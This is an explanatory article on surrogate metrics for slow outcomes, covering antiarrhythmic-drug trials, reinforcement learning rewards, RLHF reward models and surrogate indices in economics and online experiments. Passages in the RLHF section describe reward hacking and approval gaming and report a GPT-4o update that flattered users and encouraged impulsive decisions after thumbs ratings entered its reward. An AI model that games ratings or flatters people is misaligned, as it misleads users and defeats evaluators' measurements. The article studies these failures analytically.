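# Surrogate metrics and credit assignment for long-delayed outcomes in learning systems

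## Why learning systems rely on stand-ins for slow outcomes

A surrogate is a short-term measurement that people use in place of an outcome they care about but can observe only after a long delay. Medicine has used surrogates for decades. Researchers testing a cancer drug want to know whether patients live longer, but finding out takes years, so they often look at whether tumors shrink. Companies that run websites and apps also use a surrogate when they judge a redesign by two weeks of clicks. In machine learning, engineers can use a surrogate to train a system as well as to judge it, and each round of training then pushes the system's behavior toward whatever raises the surrogate.

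Suppose a woman exchanges twenty messages with an AI shopping assistant about washing machines, gives the conversation a thumbs-up and orders the machine the assistant recommended. About six weeks later, she knows whether the advice was good. Her verdict is the long-term outcome, and the thumbs-up is a surrogate for it. The company behind the assistant gets the thumbs-up the same evening, but it has to wait for her verdict and may never hear it.

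The delay makes both measurement and attribution harder. To measure the effect of a new version of the assistant, the company has to find out whether buyers end up better off with it. To attribute an outcome, it has to find out which of the twenty messages led a buyer to love the machine or send it back. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. The company can be certain that the new version leaves buyers happier without knowing which of the assistant's habits is responsible. It can also trace a thumbs-up to the exact message that earned it, but the thumbs-up may not mean that the buyer will end up better off.

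### Measuring whether a change was good

Suppose the company offers the new version to anyone who opts in, and finds that those buyers like their machines better than buyers on the old version do. This is weak evidence that the new version is better, because people who opt in may have more money or more patience with manuals, and either could make them happier with a washing machine whatever the assistant told them. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor influences both who gets the treatment and how things turn out, so the two are correlated even if the treatment has no effect.

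A randomized experiment, which online companies call an A/B test, removes the problem. The company randomly assigns each buyer to the old or the new version, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. The new version's treatment effect is how much it changes the average outcome, and the company estimates it by the difference between the two groups' averages.

Randomization does not shorten the delay, though, and software changes quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in about a year. If OpenAI had measured whether users still valued each version a year after its release, it would have had its first result after the fifth update.

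The washing-machine company runs its A/B test for a few days and compares thumbs-up rates. This gives it a sound estimate of the new version's effect on the surrogate, but no randomized evidence about the step from the surrogate to the outcome, because buyers weren't randomly assigned to give a thumbs-up. For that step, the company relies on old data in which buyers who gave a thumbs-up also tended to be content six weeks later. Using that correlation reintroduces the confounding that randomization removed from the first estimate.

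### Learning from a reward that arrives late

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines a policy as a rule for choosing an action based on the situation the learner perceives. A reward is a single number that the learner receives at each step, and it defines the goal. For the shopping assistant, the policy determines what it writes next, and the reward might be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise.

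The learner's task is to maximize reward over the long run, so what counts is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. The book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, starts from the plain sum. Practitioners usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ matters more when outcomes are slow. If one step is one day and the buyer's verdict on day 42 earns a reward of 1, the verdict adds about 0.66 to the return on day one when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.013 when γ is 0.9. In the second case, a thumbs-up on day one that also earns a reward of 1 counts about 75 times as much as the verdict. A system can therefore learn almost entirely from the surrogate even when its reward includes the true outcome.

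A value function is a learned prediction of the return from a given situation. Sutton and Barto's textbook handles delay mainly by distinguishing reward from value. A situation may bring no reward and still have a high value because rewards regularly follow it. Sutton and Barto recommend that the learner choose actions by value, but while it receives rewards directly, it has to estimate values repeatedly from its own experience. A value estimate is therefore a stand-in for a slow outcome, and it can be wrong.

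Value functions also help identify which actions affected an outcome. If the predicted return drops just after the assistant dismisses a question about the width of the machine, the drop points to that message as a possible cause weeks before the buyer measures her doorway. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes the general task, called credit assignment, as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. According to the survey, feedback in most real decision problems is noisy and late, with little or no information about causes. Many actions also have no influence on the outcome. The washing machine might have arrived dented, through no fault of the twenty messages, but the learner sees only a low reward at the end.

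### An evaluator's rating is a surrogate too

Most people have encountered reinforcement learning through chatbots, where the reward is usually based on human judgments of the chatbot's answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

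The preference data usually take the form of pairs. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the procedure, an annotator sees two answers to the same query and picks the better one, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. If the reward model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that the annotator prefers the first is

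P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An annotator is equally likely to choose either of two options with equal scores, and has about a 73 percent chance of choosing an option that leads by one point. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

An annotator choosing between two responses sees only the text, not what happens when someone follows it. A careful annotator can check a sum or a spelling on the spot, but has to guess how advice about a washing machine will work out. The reward model then learns to predict those guesses. Lambert calls reward models proxies for the true objective. When that objective is weeks away, the rating is a surrogate in the same sense as tumor size, and it can fail in the same ways.

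In machine learning, one of those ways is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behavior the designer did not want. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the classic example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and may learn to take them at the cost of losing the game. Approval gaming is reward hacking that raises an evaluator's rating without improving what the rating is meant to measure. It requires no intention to deceive. If warm, confident answers get more thumbs-up than accurate ones, training makes warm, confident answers more common.

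OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI launched the update. It began to withdraw it within days and soon described the launch as "the wrong call". The A/B tests also used thumbs ratings among their metrics, so they were poorly suited to catching what the ratings missed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The episode is limited evidence, because OpenAI combined several changes in the update and did not isolate the effect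 of the ratings. It also published no long-term outcome, so the case against the update rests on people's judgments of the model's behavior. Medicine has a better example of a surrogate that demonstrably pointed the wrong way, because the true outcome was counted in both groups.

### The drugs that fixed the heartbeat

Heart attack survivors often have premature heartbeats, which cardiologists knew by the 1980s were a bad sign. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier work in which patients with more than ten premature beats an hour had a fourfold higher death rate. The premature beats also predicted cardiac death independently of how poorly the heart's main chamber was working, so the most obvious confounder did not explain away the correlation.

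Some drugs could suppress the extra heartbeats. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer, then a deputy director at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls the reasoning that since the extra beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, drugs that removed them should reduce sudden death. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions based on this reasoning, and many thought it would be unethical to give anyone a placebo.

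The skeptics got their experiment anyway, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable monitor to see whether the premature beats subsided. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to drug or placebo. By the end of March 1989, that was 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The result is hard to explain away because a drug had already improved the surrogate in every patient compared.

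The investigators stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch (1991), a digest for physicians, reports a final count, after a mean of ten months, of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The deaths divide by cause as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
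| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The excess includes deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Tracking more short-term measurements would have done little to reveal the harm, because fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks, angina and several other nonfatal events were equally common in both groups.

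Researchers disagree about how widely the finding applies. In *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) argue that guideline writers extended it too far, to many heart conditions that the trial never studied. They cite later cohorts of patients with stable coronary disease in which flecainide did no visible harm. In one, 9.1 percent of patients on flecainide died over about three years, against 19.3 percent on alternative drugs. But these patients weren't randomized, and doctors who know the trial will tend to keep flecainide for healthier patients, so this comparison is confounded too. Tsiachris and colleagues themselves call for randomized trials. Even if they are right about the other conditions, the original inference is still wrong, because it concerned exactly the kind of patient the trial enrolled.

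### The surrogate paradox and its causes

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the general phenomenon its name. In a surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Their own version is stricter and more troubling, because in it the surrogate has a real positive effect on the outcome. Proving that the surrogate causes good outcomes is therefore not enough. They also showed that the paradox can arise with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed up to then. (The surrogacy assumption, on which the construction of a surrogate index relies, is a condition of this formal kind.)

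The statistician Tyler VanderWeele turned the three usual causes of the paradox into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces the questions.

**Might the treatment do harm by a path that bypasses the surrogate?** If a treatment raises the surrogate by 2 points, each of which raises the outcome by 3, but also directly lowers the outcome by 10, the total effect is 2 × 3 − 10 = −4. Someone watching only the surrogate would see the 2-point gain and miss the harm. This is probably what happened with the heart drugs. The mechanism was unknown in 1991, but Tsiachris and colleagues cite later evidence that slowing the electrical signal through heart muscle that is short of blood, as flecainide does, makes lethal rhythms more likely. An assistant would do harm in the same way if the reassurance that got it a thumbs-up also talked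 the buyer out of measuring her doorway.

A common cause may produce both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, buyers who already know what they need may have pleasant conversations with the assistant and also end up with machines they like. Flattering other buyers raises their ratings without teaching them what they need. If the common cause is the only problem, a treatment that raises the surrogate is useless rather than harmful. The treatment does harm when the common cause hides the fact that raising the surrogate is itself bad for people, or when the treatment also harms them in another way.

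A treatment can improve a surrogate on average and still worsen the outcome if the people whose surrogate improves are not the people whose outcome depends on it. Suppose the surrogate is a buyer's score on a short quiz about the machines on offer, and a new version of the assistant explains things more simply. Of 100 buyers, 80 have ordinary needs. Their scores rise by one point, but their satisfaction stays the same because any machine would have suited them. The other 20 have a narrow space to fill. Their scores fall by one point because the simpler explanation leaves out the dimensions, and each point is worth 5 points of later satisfaction to them. Both averages look favorable, since the average score rises by 0.6 and an extra quiz point is worth 1 point of satisfaction on average across all 100 buyers. Yet the new version lowers average satisfaction by 1 point, even though there is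 no confounding and it affects satisfaction only through what the quiz measures.

Whether a surrogate is safe to rely on depends on the treatment as much as on the surrogate. NIH notes that many drugs that lower cholesterol prevent heart attacks. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, but in a trial, women given estrogen with progestin had more cardiac events than women given a placebo. A surrogate's good record with past treatments is weak evidence that it will hold for a new one that works differently, and an assistant trained to raise its ratings may well find new ways to raise them.

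Answering VanderWeele's questions requires judgment, and "probably not" is about the best answer anyone can give. Statisticians have since looked for conditions that they can check with data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) credits Yin and colleagues (2020) with testable conditions that rule out the paradox for the average effect. A treatment can still harm some individuals while their surrogate improves, and Ma and colleagues (2021) derived bounds on the share of people affected in this way.

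## Building a surrogate index from short-term measurements

The washing-machine company can't wait six weeks for every outcome. Within a week, though, it knows, besides thumbs-up ratings, how long each buyer spent comparing machines, whether she came back with a complaint and whether she asked how returns work. Each of these is a weak surrogate on its own. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (*The Surrogate Index*, 2025) combine such measurements into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome predicted from one or more surrogates and earlier characteristics. They then use a treatment's effect on the index to estimate its effect on the outcome.

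The paper, which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, starts from a common problem in experiments. A new version raises one measurement and lowers another, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Athey and colleagues observe that researchers often play down the measurements without a statistically significant effect and weigh the others by rough judgment. A surrogate index instead weights each measurement by how much it helped to predict the outcome in past data.

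### Two datasets and one prediction

The method uses two datasets. The experimental sample comes from the new experiment, whose long-term outcomes aren't known yet. The observational sample, which is usually older, contains long-term outcomes but no record of who got the treatment, often because the treatment didn't exist at the time.

| | Treatment (W) | Surrogates (S) | Earlier characteristics (X) | Long-term outcome (Y) |
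|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental sample | known | known | known | missing |
| Observational sample | missing | known | known | known |

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, illustrate the procedure with a program that gives cash to randomly chosen parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether the cash will help the children finish high school at 18, but so far they have only the children's school enrollment, test scores and height at age ten. They also have an older dataset that followed other children from ten to 18. They use the older data to fit a formula that predicts graduation from the three age-ten measurements, then apply it to every child in the experiment. To estimate the cash's effect on graduation, they subtract the control group's average predicted chance of graduating from the cash group's.

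In symbols, the index for a person with surrogates s and earlier characteristics x is

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O]

where E[…] is an average, the vertical bar means "given", and P records which sample a person belongs to, O for observational or E for experimental. Analysts can compute this average with ordinary linear regression or with a machine-learning method such as a random forest.

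The linear case needs only multiplication. Suppose that in a shop's old data the long-term outcome rises by 0.5 for each click and by 0.1 for each minute of use. A new design adds 0.4 clicks per visitor and removes 1 minute. Its effect on the index is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10

The experiment supplies the changes in clicks and minutes, and the old data supply the weights. An error in the weights can matter as much as an error in the experiment. If the true weight on a minute were 0.2, the same design would have an effect of zero. The shortcut also requires each weight to be the same for everyone. If minutes have a higher weight for new visitors than for regulars, the analyst has to predict each visitor's outcome and average the predictions.

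### What has to be true for the index to work

The experiment must give a fair comparison. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that

W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E

where ⊥ means "is independent of", Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome she would have without it. S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding surrogates. Among people with the same earlier characteristics, then, getting the treatment has nothing to do with how well they would have done with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.

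The surrogacy assumption, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989, is

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

Once the analyst knows the surrogates, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the long-term outcome. A treated and an untreated child with the same background, test scores, enrollment and height must have the same chance of graduating.

Comparability is the assumption that surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and in the new setting:

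P ⊥ Y | S, X

Athey and colleagues believe they were the first to state this assumption explicitly, because earlier writers on surrogates took the relation between surrogate and outcome as given. The World Bank economist David McKenzie gives an example in Development Impact's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*. A researcher who tests a job-training program in Guatemala but has long-run employment records only from Mexico must assume that an early job is equally likely to lead to a later one in both countries.

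Surrogacy and comparability together let the analyst fill in the missing outcomes:

E[Y | S, X, W, P = E] = E[Y | S, X, P = E] = E[Y | S, X, P = O]

We can leave the treatment out of the prediction because surrogacy implies the left-hand equality. Comparability implies the right-hand equality, so we can base the prediction on old data.

Surrogacy is usually the hardest of these assumptions to believe. Bernard and colleagues split it into two requirements. The surrogates must carry the treatment's whole effect, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogates and the outcome. The heart drugs probably failed the first requirement, since they harmed patients by a route that bypassed the premature beats. The second is easier to overlook because it can fail even when the first holds.

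Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, illustrates this with two equations, S = T + U and Y = S + U, where T is the treatment and U is unmeasured. Suppose U is the number of free hours a streaming subscriber has each week. She spends all of them watching, and a new feature (T) adds one more hour of viewing. Her long-term value to the service (Y) is her viewing hours (S) plus her free hours. The feature changes this value only by adding an hour of viewing, so its true effect is 1.

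Two subscribers who both watch five hours can still differ in value. The one without the feature has five free hours and a value of 10, while the one with the feature has four free hours and a value of 9. Surrogacy fails because the treatment still helps predict value once viewing hours are known. In data from before the feature existed, value is always exactly twice the viewing hours. An index fitted to those data predicts value perfectly there, but it estimates the feature's effect as 2 when the true effect is 1.

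Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, consider this situation common on streaming services, because people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. They learn the weights from many past experiments. Random assignment changed the surrogates in those experiments, so free time can't explain why the outcome also changed. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) instead uses other measured variables as proxies for the hidden factor.

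McKenzie, who had studied wage subsidies for young women in Jordan, worries about a related failure, in which the treatment changes the short-term outcome of people whose long-term outcome stays the same. Suppose that of every 100 women, 40 work whatever happens, 40 never work, and 20 work only while they have the subsidy. At age 23, the subsidy raises the number in work from 40 to 60. In old records, the women who worked at 23 are still working at 30 and the others are not, so the index predicts 20 extra women in work at 30. If the subsidy ends before then, those 20 stop working and the true effect is zero. The women who worked at 23 in the old records did so for their own reasons, but surrogacy requires that a woman's reason for working at 23 make no difference to whether she works at 30.

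### Why the two datasets can't test the assumptions

An analyst would test surrogacy by comparing the long-term outcomes of treated and untreated people who have the same surrogate values. She needs the treatment, surrogates and outcome for the same people, and neither dataset has all three. Testing comparability requires long-term outcomes from the experiment, and with those she could measure the effect directly.

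Athey and colleagues prove that the three independence conditions have no testable implications, even when taken together. For any pair of datasets, each person in the experiment can be given the outcome of a random person in the old data with the same surrogates and characteristics, regardless of treatment. The completed data satisfy surrogacy and comparability by construction, so no pattern in the two original datasets can contradict the assumptions, even if they are false.

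An analyst can at least check that the old data contain people like those in the experiment. If the new version of the shopping assistant keeps some buyers talking for three hours and no earlier buyer talked for more than one, the old data give no basis for predicting those buyers' outcomes. As time passes, she can also partly test the index by treating an intermediate result as if it were the long-term outcome, as Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) suggest in an earlier version of the paper. If the index correctly predicted the effects after two, three and four years, she has more reason to trust its prediction for year nine, but this test can't detect harm that first appears in year five.

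### The clickbait ad

Athey and colleagues use an advertising example to explain why several surrogates are better than one. An informative ad makes people interested in an item and engaged with the website that sells it, and both lead to purchases. The company doesn't observe either one, but it sees clicks, a noisy sign of interest, and time on the site, a noisy sign of engagement.

In data from informative ads, people who click also tend to buy. A clickbait ad gets many clicks from people with no interest in the item, so an index with clicks as its only surrogate predicts many purchases that never happen.

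The weights from the linear example show how much another surrogate can help. Suppose that in the old data each extra click came with three extra minutes on the site. An index based only on clicks then has a weight of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 per click, because a click also stands in for the minutes that normally follow it. A clickbait ad that adds 0.4 clicks and removes 1 minute gets a predicted effect of 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.32. Adding time on the site to the index lowers the prediction to +0.10. If the ad sells nothing, the extra surrogate removes about two thirds of the error, but the predicted effect is still positive.

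Athey and colleagues claim only that combining short-term measurements will probably reduce the bias. They compare it to judging a school program by several tests, which makes it harder to succeed by teaching to any one of them. But teachers can still teach to all the tests, and an advertiser who knows that the index counts minutes spent on a page can make the page slow to read. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example from a participant at an industry workshop. Engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but a team can raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Participants generally agreed that an index performs well only on experiments of the same class as those used to build it.

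### A test on nine years of job-training data

Testing the index requires a case where the long-term outcome is already known. Athey and colleagues used Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organization MDRC ran a randomized trial of GAIN in six counties. The Riverside trial had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Staff there encouraged people to take any job they could find, while other sites put more emphasis on training.

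Researchers later followed the participants for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that period, GAIN raised the average quarterly employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance, was 1.2 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues then hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside, which became the experimental sample. For the observational sample, they took 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and hid who had been in the program. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first quarters after assignment. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect on employment so far will hold for the full nine years.

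| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (s.e.) | Surrogate index (s.e.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 (0.013) | 0.011 (0.003) |
| 3 | 0.104 (0.011) | 0.042 (0.004) |
| 6 | 0.117 (0.010) | 0.061 (0.006) |
| 12 | 0.108 (0.010) | 0.065 (0.007) |
| 24 | 0.085 (0.010) | 0.064 (0.009) |
| 36 | 0.064 (0.010) | 0.058 (0.009) |

After six quarters the naive estimate is almost twice the true effect, because GAIN helped most in the early years and its effect then faded. The index gives 0.061. It discounts the early gains because an early job was only a partial guide to later employment at the other three sites. (With all 36 quarters, the surrogates include the outcome itself and the index should match the benchmark exactly, yet it gives 0.058. Nobody should read much into how small the gap is at six quarters.)

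With a single quarter of data, the index gives an estimate of 0.011 with a standard error of 0.003. The 95 percent interval, about 0.005 to 0.017, is far from the true value. The naive estimate is closer, but only because it happens to pass near the true value as it rises. An agency that trusted the index after three months would have confidently concluded that GAIN hardly worked.

The held-out data show why. The researchers tested surrogacy directly by checking whether treatment still predicted nine-year employment in Riverside after they accounted for the surrogates. With one quarter of surrogates, an effect of 0.052 remained. Adding the 0.011 from the index gives 0.063, almost the whole benefit of the program, so most of GAIN's effect was not yet visible after one quarter. The remaining effect shrank to 0.010 with five quarters and 0.004 with six, neither distinguishable from zero.

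GAIN was a favorable case, though. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so almost a third of the total effect (0.117 × 6/36, or about 0.02) had already been observed by the end of them. The other three sites also ran versions of GAIN, so the "old" data included people who had been through a similar program. A company with a new kind of assistant has neither advantage, because on the first evening it has observed no part of the six-week verdict and none of its past buyers has used anything like the new version.

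### Precise estimates can still be wrong

After six quarters, the index has a standard error of 0.006, half the 0.012 of the nine-year experiment. The paper's abstract reports a 35 percent reduction, which appears to be left over from the 2019 version. In that version, Athey and colleagues fitted the index to Riverside's own treatment group and got a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the experiment.

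Eighteen months of data can give a more precise answer than nine years because much of what happens to people in later years, such as a factory closing or a child falling ill, has nothing to do with GAIN. These events add noise to the real outcomes, and the index leaves them out. If surrogacy is false, the index also leaves out part of the treatment's effect. In the 2019 version, Athey and colleagues point out that the index gains the most precision under the same conditions that make a violation of surrogacy most damaging. In simulations, Chen found a range of violations large enough to make the index's confidence intervals unreliable but too small for a statistical check to detect in most datasets.

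Bernard and colleagues did a similar test on nine long-running trials in developing countries. The treatments ranged from cash grants to deworming, and outcomes were measured five to 20 years later. The standard errors were again about half the size (52 percent on average), but the index underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. They suspect important surrogates were missing. They also found no sign that the bias depended on how accurately the index predicted outcomes in the old data. This is a problem for analysts, because that accuracy is the one thing they can always check.

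Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be sensible for development programs like the ones they studied, but it would be dangerous on a streaming service, where users' free time makes the index overstate the effect.

### What makes the bias large or small

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error that each false assumption causes. Both formulas use the surrogate score, which is the probability that a person got the treatment, given her surrogates and earlier characteristics. (The paper also has two alternative estimators that use this score, and for GAIN they give 0.063 and 0.065 after six quarters.)

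If surrogacy fails but comparability holds, the error is the product of two quantities, averaged over everyone in the experiment. The first is the difference in expected outcome between treated and untreated people with the same surrogates. The second is the uncertainty about who was treated that remains after seeing the surrogates, as a fraction of the uncertainty before.

The error is small if the leftover effect is small or if the surrogates nearly reveal who got the treatment. Suppose half the people got it, and the surrogates let an analyst guess whether each person did with 90 percent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36 of the original, so a leftover effect of 10 causes an error of only 3.6. The error shrinks because nearly everyone with a given pattern of surrogates had the same treatment, so the average outcome for that pattern already includes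 most of the leftover effect. This helps only if the old data include the leftover effect too. Comparability requires that they do, but for a really new treatment they probably don't.

If comparability fails but surrogacy holds, the error depends on the gap between the old prediction and the right prediction for the new setting. The formula multiplies this gap by how much a person's surrogates change the probability that she got the treatment, and again takes the average. The error is small if the old relation between surrogates and outcome still roughly holds, or if the treatment barely changes the surrogates. If both assumptions fail, the total error is the sum of the two errors, which may reinforce or offset each other.

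A gap that is the same for everyone does not bias the estimated effect, because it shifts the predictions for treated and untreated people equally and cancels in the subtraction. This probably explains why the index was almost right in GAIN even though comparability was violated. With six quarters of surrogates, people in Riverside had nine-year employment 0.011 below that of similar people at the other sites, a statistically clear difference. The test measured the average gap between the sites, so it would not detect the kind of gap that does cause bias, in which an early job predicts a larger increase in later employment at one site than at another.

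An analyst learns very little from six quarters of GAIN data without assuming both surrogacy and comparability. If she drops surrogacy, the effect on employment could lie anywhere from −0.186 to 0.124. If she keeps surrogacy but drops comparability, the range is −0.076 to 0.194. Both ranges include negative effects, so she can't rule out that the program reduced employment. These ranges are finite only because employment has lower and upper limits. For an outcome with neither limit, the data can't rule out any effect.

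Analysts can narrow the range by assuming something weaker than perfect surrogacy. In the 2019 version, Athey and colleagues assumed that treatment explains at most 1 percent of the variation in nine-year employment (the real figure was 0.66 percent). The estimated range then excluded zero after five quarters. When they allowed 5 percent, it took 18 quarters. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) let the analyst specify how treatment and outcome remain linked after accounting for the surrogates, and they calculate the resulting effect. If the analyst can't specify the link, they give a range, which describes what the company knows more fairly than a single number would.

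### Choosing the outcome, the surrogates and the window

An outcome should be defined for everyone in the experiment. As Chen points out, satisfaction after a purchase exists only for people who buy. If the new assistant persuades hesitant visitors to order a washing machine, the buyers in the two groups are different kinds of people, and comparing their satisfaction is no longer a randomized comparison. The company could instead ask whether each person who opened a chat owns a machine she likes six weeks later, but this would count a visitor as a failure if the assistant rightly advised her to keep her old, noisy machine. No surrogate index can repair a badly chosen outcome. If the six-week outcome is a survey that a friendly reminder email can sway, the index will predict survey answers rather than satisfaction.

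The simplest surrogate is an autosurrogate, the short-term version of the long-term outcome itself, such as the naive estimate in GAIN. Sigerson and colleagues report that people who run experiments on online platforms often find autosurrogates hard to beat, but they mostly judge a surrogate by whether it leads to the same launch decision. The naive GAIN estimate met that standard because it had the right sign throughout. It is inadequate only for deciding whether the program is worth its cost. Autosurrogates also do poorly when the outcome is a rare event such as booking a trip, when the product is new, or when revenue now comes at the expense of engagement. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a case where using a longer horizon helped. An index of predicted 18-month revenue matched the treatment's realized effect after the first month, whereas choosing whom to target by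 revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

An analyst who builds a fuller index should look for measurements on every route by which the treatment might help or harm. The 2019 paper recommends surrogates with a strong link to either the outcome or the treatment. A measurement that the treatment changes a lot is worth considering even if it predicts the outcome only modestly, because leaving it out may hide a whole route. Once surrogacy holds, fewer surrogates are better because extra ones add noise. The workshop participants also distrusted elaborate indices because nobody could explain to a decision-maker why the number had changed.

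A short window gives a quick answer but may miss most of the effect, as in GAIN's first quarter. A longer window takes more time and eventually makes the estimate less precise. GAIN's standard error rose from 0.006 with six quarters to 0.009 with 24. Athey and colleagues therefore prefer the shortest window that satisfies surrogacy, but for a new treatment nobody knows how long that is. They hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that the next job-training evaluation can reuse their surrogates and window length. McKenzie would like the window to include some time after the treatment has ended, so that the women who worked only for the subsidy have had a chance to stop. A permanent change to a product has no such post-treatment period.

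The company also doesn't have to rely on the index for long. Once the earliest buyers in the experiment reach six weeks, it has actual outcomes from both groups. If there are enough of these buyers and they are representative of the rest, Chen recommends basing the main estimate on their outcomes, using predictions only to reduce noise, and keeping the surrogate index as a secondary check.

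## Testing a surrogate against long experiments

The washing-machine company can check its surrogate by running a few of its A/B tests for six weeks. It can then compare the surrogate-based estimate of the new version's effect, made after a few days, with the buyers' own judgments at the end. A long-run experiment is a randomized comparison that runs until researchers can measure the long-term outcome directly. A single one proves little, because chance affects both results, so large platforms compare the two across many past experiments.

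### What counts as passing

The stricter standard is that the surrogate gives unbiased estimates, so its errors average to zero over many experiments. The looser standard is that it leads to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. Suppose a new version of the assistant adds 1 point to buyers' satisfaction, but the company's surrogate-based estimate is 3. The company is right to launch the new version, even though the estimate is three times the true gain. But if the new version costs so much that it needs a gain of 2 points to pay for itself, the same error leads the company to launch something that loses money.

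Unbiased estimates don't guarantee good decisions either. A surrogate that overstates half of all effects by 5 points and understates the other half by 5 is right on average but useless for deciding whether to make a change whose real effect is 1 point.

Companies mostly use the looser standard. At the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, participants from two organizations reported that their surrogate indices, fitted to observational data, usually led to the same launches as the long-term results. Participants also warned that companies run so few long experiments that these checks often have too little data to reveal a broken assumption.

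### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked a surrogate on 1,098 arms from 200 Netflix tests. An arm is one of the versions that a test compares with the existing product. All the tests concerned the algorithms that personalize what members see. The long-term outcome was a daily measurement averaged over the 63 days after a member entered the test.

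Their surrogate index used only the first 14 days of that same measurement, so it was an autosurrogate. They fitted a weight for each day by linear regression, either on the same members' data from before the test or on data from a similar test. They estimated each arm's effect twice, once from the index and once from the full 63 days.

The two estimates led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that Netflix launches a change only if its effect is positive and statistically significant. Under that rule, the 63-day results supported 79 percent of the launches based on the index (its precision), and using the index would lead to 65 percent of the launches supported at 63 days (its recall). So for every 100 changes that Netflix would launch after 63 days, a team using the index would launch 65 of them and about 17 others. None of the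 extra launches had a significantly negative effect at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because two-week tests let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and running about 53 percent more would make up for the missed launches. The calculation assumes that the extra experiments test equally good ideas, that effects add up and that running more tests costs almost nothing. It also leaves out any harm from the 17 unsupported launches.

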